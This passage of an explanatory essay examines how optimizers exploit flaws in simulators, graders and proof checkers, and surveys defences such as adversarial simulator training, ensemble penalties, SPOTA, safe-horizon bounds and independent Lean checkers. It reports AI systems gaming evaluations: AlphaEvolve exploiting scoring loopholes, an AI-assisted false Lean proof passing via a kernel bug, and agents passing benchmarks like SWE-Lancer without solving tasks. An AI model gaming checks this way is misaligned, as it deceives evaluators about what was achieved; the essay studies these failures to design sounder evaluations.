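If 200 training runs turned up six different exploits, four of them only once, the chance that the next run finds a new one is about 4/200, or 2%. This estimate helps designers decide whether to continue the same kind of search, but it doesn't apply to a stronger optimizer, because the 200 runs didn't sample that optimizer's behavior.

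The estimate also requires a count of distinct flaws. The fuzzing study counted failing inputs, and thousands of these may come from a few mistakes in the code. Its inputs weren't independent either, since the tool chose each one based on earlier results. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their testing can't guarantee that an engine is correct.

### A game between the simulator and the policy

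*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, by Dann, Mansour and Mohri, turns the patching loop into a game with a mathematical solution. One player chooses a learned simulator, and the other chooses the policy whose simulated return is furthest from its real one:

$$\min_{\text{sim}}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|$$

The hard part is finding the worst policy, because nobody can try every policy. The paper's main result turns this search into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

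#### Turning prediction errors into rewards

The argument starts from the earlier formula for the gap between simulated and real returns, but with visits counted in the real system and states valued by their simulated return.

Two quantities limit how much one wrong prediction can change that value. Let *W*(*s*, *a*) be the average distance by which the simulator puts the robot in the wrong place after action *a* in state *s*. (Formally it is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which one would have to move the predicted outcomes to match the real ones.) Let *L* be the most that the simulated value can change per unit of distance. A single wrong prediction then changes the return by at most γ*LW*(*s*, *a*), and adding up the visits gives

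$$\big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|\;\le\;\gamma L\sum_{s,a}F^{\pi}_{\text{real}}(s,a)\,W(s,a)$$

The sum on the right has the form of a return, with *W* in place of the reward. The paper uses this to define a new task, the *Error-MDP*, in which the robot moves as it does in reality but earns reward for being where the simulator is wrong. The gap between any policy's simulated and real returns is at most γ*L* times the best possible return in this task, and any standard learning algorithm can search for that best return.

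For example, suppose γ is 0.99 and the value changes by at most 2 points per centimetre. If the simulator is wrong by 0.01 centimetres everywhere, every policy scores 1 in the new task, and no return can be wrong by more than about 2 points. If the simulator is wrong by 0.5 centimetres in one pose that the robot can hold from the start, holding that pose scores 50 and the limit on the error rises to 99 points. A robot trained on the new task would go straight to that pose. In the earlier example, it would also wedge its foot, because the real robot then stays put while the simulator predicts that it shoots forward.

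#### The training loop

The method uses three neural networks: the simulator, a policy that collects data, and a *critic* that estimates *W*. The critic scores each next state and learns to maximize the difference between the average scores of real and simulated ones. The scores of two states can't differ by more than the distance between the states. Under this constraint, the largest possible difference between the averages equals the Wasserstein distance.

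In each round, the policy collects data from the real system, the critic learns where the simulator's predictions differ from that data, and the simulator learns to reduce the difference. The critic's estimate becomes the policy's new reward, so the policy next explores where the simulator is now most wrong.

The paper proves that an idealized version of this loop approaches a balance in which neither side can gain much by changing, provided each player's average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The proof requires a loss function with a single valley. The loss has this shape as a function of the predicted probabilities, but not as a function of a neural network's weights. The proof also guarantees only the best simulator that the chosen type of network can represent, which may still have flaws.

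In practice, the loop needs a limit on how heavily training can weight the newly collected data. In a test on Hopper, the error in the difficult regions was 0.077 with a limit of 3. With a limit of 10, it was 0.119 and varied more between runs. Ordinary training gave 0.140.

#### What the experiments found

In a small navigation example, an agent has to cross from left to right through a gap in a wall, and a strong wind in and before the gap pushes it down. The initial data came from random movement and rarely covered the gap, so the first simulator predicted the wind badly there. The critic found the error, and the next rounds of data came mostly from that area. The final simulator correctly predicted the downward push.

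The next experiment used five simulated machines whose motion changes abruptly in some regions, such as where a foot hits the ground. The researchers deliberately gave the simulators little initial data from those regions. They compared the method with ordinary training on the initial data.

| Machine | Error in abrupt regions, ordinary training | Error in abrupt regions, game | Improvement there | Improvement on average |
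|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.178 | 0.081 | 2.20 times | 0.72 times (worse) |
| Reacher | 0.154 | 0.100 | 1.55 times | 1.35 times |
| Hopper | 0.140 | 0.075 | 1.86 times | 1.47 times |
| Swimmer | 0.383 | 0.205 | 1.86 times | 1.53 times |
| Half Cheetah | 0.235 | 0.135 | 1.74 times | 1.73 times |

The pendulum simulator's average error rose even though its predictions improved where it mattered, so a designer who looked only at average error would have rejected it. Part of the improvement must come from the extra data, since ordinary training included none from the neglected regions. Halving an error may not remove an exploit.

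The most persuasive test compared policies trained in different simulators. Each method had a million steps in the real environment to build a simulator, and the researchers then trained a new policy entirely inside it, using the same algorithm each time. On four tasks, such as swinging a pole upright on a cart, policies trained in the game's simulators earned close to the best possible return in the real environment. The comparison method, which collected its data with an agent pursuing the ordinary reward, failed on three of the four.

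#### What the method requires

The method has to query the real system, which in these experiments was also a simulation. For the accuracy tests, the researchers could sample the outcome of any state and action, which is impossible with a physical robot. The policy tests used ordinary runs in MuJoCo. At 20 actions a second, a million steps would take a real robot about 14 hours, and many of those steps would be in situations its simulator predicts worst, such as falls. A simulator trained against MuJoCo also learns MuJoCo's own flaws, so a simulated cheetah could still cartwheel in it.

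The guarantee also depends on coverage. It contains the same ratio of visits that limits a clean test, so it does not hold if the data miss a state that a policy can reach. Searching for errors reduces this risk only as far as the searching policy succeeds, and that policy is itself an optimizer with limits.

The reward for error is also a rough substitute for the original goal. If a simulator left out the television static in the earlier example, the data-collecting policy would earn points for watching the screen, even though the static doesn't affect any return. The limit *L* can also be very large for a walking robot, because a difference of one centimetre can determine whether it falls.

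### Repairing a simulator from human judgements

When nobody can collect more real data, people may be able to point out obvious errors. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose showing a person two short rollouts from a learned simulator and asking which is more physically realistic. If ℓ(*x*) is the logarithm of the probability that the simulator assigns to rollout *x*, the method models the person's choice as

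$$P(x_1\text{ preferred to }x_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(x_1)-\ell(x_2))}}$$

Training adjusts the simulator to make the preferred rollouts more probable, so the wording of the question people are asked matters. In one example, an agent reaches the exit of a maze in three steps by passing through a wall, while another takes seven steps along the corridor. People who are asked which agent did better might choose the first, and training would then reinforce the exploit, whereas people who are asked which looks realistic would choose the second.

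A single preference carries little information. Learning small puzzle games from scratch took about a million preferences, when a thousand recorded steps are normally enough. RENEW needs fewer because it trains several simulators and asks mostly about situations in which they disagree. With 1,600 preferences, it raised the share of correct predictions in a 10-by-10 maze from 87.6% to 97.2%, while asking about random situations raised it to 93.2%. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, asking about random situations made the simulator worse, probably because training overwrote things it had already learned.

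In these experiments, a program that knew the true rules gave the answers instead of people, so the answers contained no human mistakes. The researchers also measured prediction errors but didn't train a policy to see whether it still found exploits. A person would easily spot an agent walking through a wall, but probably not a friction coefficient that is 20% too low or a two-centimetre overlap that lasts four milliseconds.

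### Keeping rollouts short

Designers can also leave the flaws in place and make them harder to reach. One way is to start each simulated run from a recorded real state and stop it after a few steps, before errors build up. If a simulator has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, the chance of at least one error is about 5% after five steps and 63% after 100.

In the wedged-foot example, the robot needs 20 steps to reach the glitch, so an optimizer using 15-step rollouts that start from normal walking never receives the reward. But the same limit also rules out useful behavior that takes more than 15 steps. Designers usually make up for this by adding a learned estimate of the return after the cut-off, which can bring the problem back. If the estimate is too high for one pose on the way to the glitch, the policy learns to go there, and the error spreads backward as it did in the engine-replacement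 example. Short rollouts also don't protect against a glitch that gives reward within a few steps or lies close to a recorded state.

Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, report a case where this kind of restraint seems to have worked. Their planner takes five action sequences proposed by a learned policy, improves each with one gradient step in a learned simulator, carries out only the first action of the best one, then replans from the resulting real state. They tested for exploitation on Acrobot Swingup, in which a two-part pendulum has to swing itself upright, using three training runs and ten test episodes per run. The predicted and actual returns differed only slightly. They suggest this was because the planner looks only a short distance ahead and replans constantly.

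The planner was also a weak optimizer. It consulted the simulator 75 times per decision, compared with 120,000 times for two older planners in the comparison. It stayed close to what the policy already did, and its average return on this task was 147 out of a possible 1,000, so nothing suggests that it was exploiting a large error. Spieler and Behnke think simulators of other environments may be less accurate. In other tests, planning further ahead or taking more gradient steps sometimes lowered the score, and they think an inaccurate simulator may be the reason.

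### Penalties where simulators disagree

Another restraint is the kind of penalty that the ANYmal simulator used, which subtracts from the reward the disagreement among several simulators trained on the same data:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r_{\text{sim}}(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here *u* is the disagreement between the simulators, and λ sets how heavily to penalize it. The simulators should agree where data are plentiful, but their predictions tend to differ where data are thin, so the penalty keeps the policy away from those thin regions.

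Choosing λ is difficult because a penalty large enough to remove an exploit can also remove useful behaviour. Suppose the wedged pose earns 10 points per step with a disagreement of 2, and normal running earns 1 point with a disagreement of 0.15. With λ = 5, the wedged pose scores 0 after the penalty and running scores 0.25. A slow shuffle that earns 0.3 points with no disagreement now scores highest, so the robot shuffles instead of running. The penalty had much the same effect on the ANYmal policy that learned to stand still.

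Spieler and Behnke's results are similarly mixed. They measured disagreement among the networks that estimate future returns. On a task with a running dog, episodes with more disagreement had much lower returns, with rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93, so disagreement was a good warning sign. Yet when they added a penalty for disagreement to the planner TD-MPC2, its average score on a set of humanoid robot tasks fell from 761 to 166, mostly because its score on one reaching task fell from 5,037 to 399. With the penalty, a second planner, BMPC, improved slightly on two sets of tasks and got worse on the humanoid set.

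Even a well-chosen penalty can't detect a mistake that all the simulators share. Suppose each simulator's error is a shared part *b* plus an independent part with standard deviation σ. The average squared error is then

$$b^2+\sigma^2$$

but the disagreement measures only σ. If the recordings contain no falls, five simulators trained on them may all predict that the robot stays upright. Their disagreement is then close to zero, and so is the penalty. The ANYmal simulators came close to this. RENEW has the same weakness, because it asks few questions about situations in which the simulators agree.

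### Randomized simulators and a stopping rule

Randomizing a simulator's masses, friction and delays defeats exploits that depend on particular values. Suppose the wedged-foot glitch earns 818 points in some versions of the simulator and nothing in the others, while normal walking earns 100 points in all of them. If the glitch works in fewer than about 12% of versions, it earns less on average than walking, so an optimizer that maximizes the average return gives it up.

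A more cautious optimizer can train on the versions of the simulator in which its policy does worst. If it trains only on the worst tenth, the glitch has to work in more than nine versions out of ten to be worth using. In *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, Muratore, Treede and colleagues tested one such method, EPOpt, on balancing a ball on a plate. It did better than ordinary averaging in a few extreme conditions, such as very low rolling friction, but worse in most others.

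The same paper introduces SPOTA, a rule for deciding when a policy has trained on enough versions. It builds on the simulation optimization bias, the amount by which a policy looks too good on the versions it trained on. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a candidate policy on a random set of simulator versions.
2. Draw several new sets of versions, and on each one train a reference policy that starts as a copy of the candidate.
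3. Run the candidate and each reference on that reference's own versions, from the same starting positions, and record how much better the reference does. Count a negative difference as zero.
4. Calculate an upper confidence limit on the average difference.
5. Stop if the limit is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, start again with more versions.

If retraining on new simulator versions improves the policy a lot, the candidate was fitted too closely to the versions it was trained on. If retraining hardly helps, the candidate should also do well on other versions from the same distribution. The limit comes from resampling the recorded differences many times. It equals twice their average minus a low percentile of the resampled averages. For example, an average of 40 points and a low percentile of 30 give a limit of 50.

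For the policy that Muratore and colleagues tested, the limit was 55.34 points. They called returns above 350 excellent and those below 300 mediocre, so a policy could drop from excellent to mediocre and still be within the guarantee. The check also takes a lot of computing time. If ten references each train on as many versions as the candidate, only one-eleventh of the training runs go into the policy the robot will use.

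A difference near zero can mean that the candidate is good or that the reference training got stuck, since reinforcement learning often ends at a policy that is better only than similar policies. Starting each reference from the candidate makes getting stuck more likely.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to versions drawn from the same distribution. Muratore and colleagues point out that switching physics engines already violates this condition, because the engines process some parameters, such as friction, differently. If the wedged-foot glitch is in the contact code, it exists in every version. The candidate scores 818 points, and so does every reference, because retraining finds nothing better. The differences are all zero, so the upper limit is zero, and SPOTA stops at the first check with a policy that scores no points on a real floor.

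## Can an evaluation environment stay sound against a searcher stronger than its designers?

A passing score *c* and a tolerance ε make the definition of soundness exact. An evaluation environment is sound over a set of policies Π if

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\ge c\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\ge c-\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi$$

This condition does not depend on the searcher. If Π contains every possible policy, no searcher can produce a false pass, however much stronger it is than the designers. If Π contains only the kinds of behaviour the designers tested, a stronger searcher is more likely to return a policy outside Π.

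### Every imperfect simulator reverses some ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies a weaker requirement, that the simulator put policies in the right order. Its definition of an exploitable simulator is one for which the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi)>J_{\text{real}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{sim}}(\pi')>J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$$

A simulator that overrates every policy by 100 points isn't exploitable in this sense, though all its scores are wrong.

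The main theorem shows that a simulator ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from reality, unless it gives every policy the same return or ranks all policies exactly as reality does. A policy here is a table of probabilities, such as "in state 3, go left 62% of the time", and the theorem requires the set of policies to contain at least one such table together with every table close to it. The proof covers systems with a finite number of states and actions.

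At any policy, the gradient of the real return is the direction of small adjustments that raises it fastest, and the simulated return has its own gradient. When the two directions differ, a small change can raise the simulated return while lowering the real one. Suppose raising one probability adds 1 point per unit to the real return and raising another adds nothing, but in simulation these changes add 0.8 and 0.6 points per unit. Lowering the first probability by 0.03 and raising the second by 0.1 then lowers the real return by 0.03 points and raises the simulated return by 0.036. The policies before and after the change form a reversed pair, because the simulator ranks the worse one higher.

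A simulator can avoid this only if the gradients of the simulated return and the true return point the same way throughout the neighbourhood. But each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, so agreement in a small region extends to the whole space. A simulator that ranks every policy near one point correctly therefore ranks all policies correctly, and the theorem already excludes such simulators.

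Searching only among good policies doesn't remove the problem, because reversed pairs exist even among policies within any chosen distance of the best one. It does limit the damage. If every policy in a set is within 0.01 points of the best real return, a reversal among them lowers the real return by at most 0.01 points. The theorem gives no minimum size for a reversal, and an optimizer won't necessarily end up at the worse policy of the pair.

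A designer could instead allow only a short list of policies. For flawed rewards, an older theorem gives a partial solution. For almost any finite list, there is a reward that ties some policies the intended reward ranks differently, but never reverses a pair. No such general guarantee holds for simulators. In the counterexample, one policy earns the reward at every step, one never earns it and one is always in between, whatever the physics. Every simulator ranks these three correctly, so a searcher can't exploit any simulator here. The example rules out a general theorem but doesn't show that short lists are dangerous. A short list is safe whenever the real returns differ from one another by more than twice the simulator's largest error.

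### How short a horizon is safe

Designers may not care about tiny reversals, so the paper also defines a version with a tolerance ε. A reversal counts only if reality prefers π by more than ε and the simulator prefers π′ by more than ε. Adding these two gaps gives

$$\big[J_{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\big]+\big[J_{\text{sim}}(\pi')-J_{\text{real}}(\pi')\big]>2\varepsilon$$

so the simulator must misjudge at least one of the two policies by more than ε. The tight form of the simulation lemma limits how far it can misjudge any policy. Setting that limit equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives the longest horizon at which no such reversal is possible:

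$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

Here rewards lie between 0 and 1, and δ is again the largest share of probability the simulator assigns to the wrong next state. With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the square root is √400.81 ≈ 20.02, so the safe horizon is (1.1 + 20.02)/2, or about 10.6 steps.

| Misplaced probability per step (δ) | Tolerated reversal (ε) | Safe horizon (steps) |
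|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10.6 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 32.6 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 105.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 32.2 |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 100.6 |

The safe horizon is roughly √(ε/δ), so planning ten times further ahead requires a simulator a hundred times more accurate. Each action in Half Cheetah lasts 0.05 seconds, so 10.6 steps is about half a second of running.

The guarantee covers every set of policies and depends only on the error, the tolerance and the horizon. It therefore holds even against a far stronger optimizer, and designers can't extend it just by being more ingenious.

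The formula is often pessimistic. In two small examples with γ = 0.9, where the highest possible return is 10, the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35 points, while the formula allowed for 8.79 and 8.52. The definition also permits more harm than the tolerance ε suggests. Because it requires both gaps to exceed ε, a simulator can score a policy slightly higher than another even when that policy is really almost 2ε worse.

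For robots, the larger difficulty is that δ is a maximum over all states and actions, which testing can't establish. δ also doesn't measure how far off a prediction is. If a simulator without randomness places a foot one micrometre from where it really lands, it gives all its probability to the wrong outcome, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1.1 steps. A useful guarantee for a walking robot would need an error measured in distance, like the one in the game between simulator and policy.

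### Small errors under strong search

*Optimization Amplifies*, a 2018 essay by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, makes the general argument that strong search turns negligible errors into decisive ones. One of its examples is that the largest of many random draws is nearly always extreme, which is the effect behind the optimizer's curse.

In another of Garrabrant's examples, a search draws numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. With ten draws, the winner is near 0 about as often as near 1, and changing 0.499 to 0.501 barely affects this. With a million draws, the winner for 0.499 is almost certainly next to 1, because 1 is 0.501 away and 0 is only 0.499 away. For 0.501, it is almost certainly next to 0. Since the same small change barely affects the weak search but reverses the result of the strong one, a team can't learn from a weak optimizer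 how much a small simulator error will matter under a stronger one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, calls a closely related argument *Goodhart's curse*. It combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target. He argues that the wider the search for a high score, the more the winning score overstates how well the true goal is met.

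Garrabrant asks for the kind of understanding that engineers have of steam engines and rockets. He doesn't demand certainty, which he considers an impossibly high standard.

How much harm the amplification does depends on how common extreme errors are. When errors and true returns are both normally distributed, a fixed share of the winner's lead is real. When errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution, the highest scores can consist almost entirely of error, and the winner may be no better than an average policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that in this case the usual penalty for departing from a starting policy doesn't help. A policy can raise its average score by *M* points if it produces outcomes that score *R* with probability *M*/*R*. If the starting policy produces them with probability *q*, the penalty is about

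$$\frac{M}{R}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{M/R}{q}\right)$$

Suppose *q* = 1/*R*³, a heavy tail. For *M* = 10 and *R* = 1,000,000, the penalty is only about 0.0003, and it approaches zero as *R* grows. Under a normal distribution, *q* shrinks so fast that the penalty rises with *R*. The paper's measurements of several reward models fitted a light tail. Nobody seems to have measured the tails of physics engines' errors, but a can jumping from 0.2 to 22 metres per second doesn't look like an error drawn from a normal distribution.

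In a reply, the researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, blames a particular design, in which one part of a system proposes plans and tries to get the highest rating from another part that grades them. An agent that doesn't aim for the rating won't search for the grader's mistakes. This helps with a finished robot, which runs a fixed policy, but the training that produced the policy still kept whatever scored highest.

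One reader used Garrabrant's opening puzzle to argue against him. The number 82,000 is written with only 0s and 1s in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5, and nobody has found a number above 1 for which this is also true in base 6. The reader pointed out that if no such number exists, a superintelligence won't find one.

### Games and proofs

Some evaluation environments stay sound against a searcher stronger than their designers because their rules define the task rather than approximate it. A policy that wins in a chess program has won a real game of chess, so more search produces better play.

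Formal proofs are the same kind of environment for mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that software has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular such software among mathematicians. *Lecture 14* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes its design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel applies a fixed set of rules to every step, regardless of the proof's source.

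This lets people accept work that nobody could read. Hales reports that people spent about 20 work-years writing the 500,000-line formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Checking is possible because it is much easier than discovery. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents a benchmark based on this "generator-verifier gap", in which each problem requires a hard discovery but a program can check the answer.

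#### A weak verifier and an unlimited prover

A verifier can do far less work than the prover and still be sound. Suppose a powerful machine has multiplied two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and columns, and presents the product *C*. The ordinary way to repeat the calculation takes a billion multiplications. The verifier instead flips 1,000 coins to make a random column *r* of 0s and 1s, and checks whether

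$$A(Br)=Cr$$

This takes about three million multiplications. If *C* is right, the two sides always agree. If some entry of *C* is wrong, changing only the coin that multiplies it from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two sides in that row, so they can agree there for at most one of the coin's two values. Each round therefore catches a wrong answer at least half the time, and the chance of missing it in all 20 rounds is below one in a million.

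The limit holds even for a prover with unlimited computing power, because the prover must present *C* before the verifier flips the coins. A prover that knew the coin flips in advance could easily construct a wrong table that passes.

In an *interactive proof*, the verifier also asks questions. Imagine a colour-blind person whose friend says that two balls have different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls behind their back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks the friend whether they were swapped. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, however clever they are. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that, through such questioning, a fast verifier with coins can check any claim that a computer with a modest memory could settle in unlimited time, such as which player wins from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

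The method requires an exact claim. "This policy will walk on a real floor" becomes exact only if someone writes down exact equations for the floor, and those equations may be wrong.

### Bugs in the proof checker

Even a sound method can be implemented with faulty code. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel omitted a check on certain nested definitions, so a malformed expression in one position could make it accept a proof of anything. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, and his colleagues released a fix within an hour of the report.

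The disproof also passed an outdated version of nanoda, an independently written checker. Nanoda did inspect the position that the kernel skipped, but this version had an unrelated bug that its developers had fixed about a week earlier. The proof filled that position with the kind of expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had read the report on nanoda's bug. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the attack worked even against Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for judging untrusted proofs.

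Other errors were found the same summer. Patrick Hulin found a kernel bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, though according to Lean this one didn't affect Comparator. An OpenAI system specialized in cybersecurity found several more. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text, that let Lean display a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked. Asking Lean to list the axioms behind that proof exposes the problem.

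Researchers disagree about the remedy. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues for smaller kernels and writes that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. Systems such as HOL Light build complicated definitions on top of very few rules, so a mistake in that upper layer can't produce a false theorem.

Newer evidence supports using independent checkers. According to de Moura, nanoda rejected every error that the OpenAI system found. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records another kernel bug, caused by two different expressions receiving the same numerical fingerprint. Checkers that build the relevant rule themselves also rejected that error. In these cases, people already had the bug and used it to test the checkers. A second checker would have blocked an attack, but it did not reveal the flaws.

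A proof checker's kernel is wrong only where somebody made a mistake, whereas a physics engine is slightly wrong almost everywhere, so patching a kernel can come to an end. Mathematicians can even prove a checker correct. Paulson mentions Candle, a version of HOL Light with such a proof. lean4lean, the corresponding project for Lean, had not yet covered the definitions involved in the Collatz bug, and de Moura expects that finishing that part would have exposed the bug.

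Reviewers quickly noticed that Kumar's disproof was a cheat. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a participant bets that within a year a false Lean proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect proof checker verifies only the statement it is given. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about formal mathematics, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because no proof of the false statement will pass.

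Mistakes that make a formal statement too easy to prove are dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made one in a version of the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. Karazoupis used such a subtraction in place of an exact equation, which let the primes 3 and 3 pass as a sum for every even number from 6 up. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. The pair was wrong for 999,997 of the 999,998 even numbers he tested.

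Honest work can have the same gap. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of the papers in its October 2026 collection, and Xena counts around 38 packages that don't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed they did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper.

Checking a theorem's statement can itself take a lot of work. A system built by the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the system could prove it.

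Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show a different mismatch, between OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the written proof that accompanied it. The theorem that Lean checked still holds, but readers can't rely on Lean's check for the steps in the written proof.

In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura expects learning agents to "exploit every shortcut". Comparator blocks one such shortcut, proving an easier theorem under the same name. A person writes the theorem and leaves the proof blank, and the tool compares the finished solution with that original. This doesn't help if the person stated the original theorem incorrectly.

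### Scoring programs that stand in for a proof

Most tasks have no proof checker, so designers write a scoring program instead. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and a scoring program selects which versions to keep. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), and it matched most of the best known results and improved several.

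It also found loopholes in the scoring, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". Some came from checking a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function has to be positive on the whole interval from 0 to 1, and the scoring program tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200π*x*) equals 1 at each of those points and −1 halfway between them. With more test points, the search would just look for a faster wave.

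A margin repairs the check. If the function's slope never exceeds *L* and the test points are a distance *h* apart, the function can fall by at most *Lh*/2 before the nearest test point. The program should therefore require

$$f(x_k)\ge \frac{Lh}{2}\quad\text{at every test point }x_k$$

For cos(200π*x*) the slope reaches 628, so the required value is 3.14, and the function fails. The check is now sound against any searcher for every function that obeys the slope limit, but it also rejects some functions that are positive.

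Georgiev and colleagues went further on one problem, about small sets that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve proposed constructions and scored them on particular prime numbers. A second AI system derived a formula for their size, which the researchers compared with the actual sizes. A third system produced a full Lean proof in three dimensions, but the four-dimensional argument was too hard for it, so people checked that proof by hand. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, accordingly gives mathematicians the job of designing scoring programs that reflect the intended mathematics.

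Benchmarks for AI agents can't check success as exactly as a proof checker can, because "the agent did the job" has no exact definition. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that τ-bench overestimated agents' performance by 40% because it let them list every possible answer. SWE-Lancer let agents score 100% without solving any task. OSWorld, a test of computer use, instead underestimated performance on its browser tasks by 28% because the websites had changed.

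Wang and colleagues found in 2026 that all ten popular agent benchmarks they audited were exploitable, nine of them on almost every task. The flaws were mostly in the benchmarks' overall design rather than in single tasks, and a searcher didn't have to be stronger than the designers to exploit them.

Checking a grader before publication helps. For *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a separate team attacked the finished grader and found six faults, which the designers fixed before reporting any results. Two of the faults let an agent pass by copying a value or reading a total from a summary page, and others rejected correct work. But such an audit is limited by the ability of the attackers available at the time. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) argues that weaknesses which were harmless when a benchmark appeared become exploitable as agents improve. It proposes looking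 for passes that agents didn't earn, patching those tasks, rerunning them and repeating the review.

### Real trials and how they wear out

Real-world trials have no simulator flaws, so designers can use them to check whatever the search returns. Their measurements can still mislead, as they did with the evolved radio. The trials also miss rare failures, because a robotics team can run only a few hundred of them.

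Reusing the same trials to choose between policies makes them less informative, because the choice favors policies that got lucky. Suppose a team gives 100 policies 20 trials each, and every policy has a true success rate of 50%. There is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds in 15 or more trials, in which case a team that keeps the best policy will report a success rate of at least 75%.

More test situations reduce this effect, but the number required depends on how the team uses the results. Let a team draw *n* situations, such as rooms and objects, at random from those the robot will face. For a single policy, the chance that its success rate on them differs from its true rate by more than *t* is at most 2e^(−2*nt*²). With *t* = 0.1 and 95% confidence, this requires 185 situations. For *k* policies fixed in advance, the chances add up, and the requirement becomes

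$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2t^2}$$

The guarantee is weaker if the team uses earlier verdicts to train each new policy. After *k* pass-or-fail verdicts, there are 2ᵏ possible histories, and each could lead to a different final policy. The guarantee has to cover all of these policies, so 2ᵏ replaces *k* in the formula.

| Verdicts | Situations needed, policies fixed in advance | Situations needed, policies adapted to verdicts |
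|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 531 |
| 100 | 415 | 3,650 |
| 1,000 | 530 | 34,800 |

If policies are fixed in advance, producing a hundred times as many verdicts takes less than twice as many test situations, but if policies are adapted in response to earlier verdicts, the number of situations needed grows almost in proportion to the number of verdicts. These figures are for the worst case, and a team that adapts only a little can reuse its tests for longer.

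As with the safe horizon, the calculation doesn't depend on the searcher's strength, but it requires that the searcher learn only the verdicts. Engineers who film a fall, work out its cause and correct the simulator learn much more than one pass or fail. The corrections are worth making because they improve the simulator, but the rooms where the robot fell then become part of its training.

Teams can hold back some situations until the final decision, or draw new ones for each round, just as the verifier of the multiplied tables flips new coins for each answer. Testing in new situations takes time, though. The navigation team needed about 40 hours to run 405 trials on a real robot. At that pace, 185 trials in new rooms would take about 18 hours per round, not counting the time to arrange the furniture.
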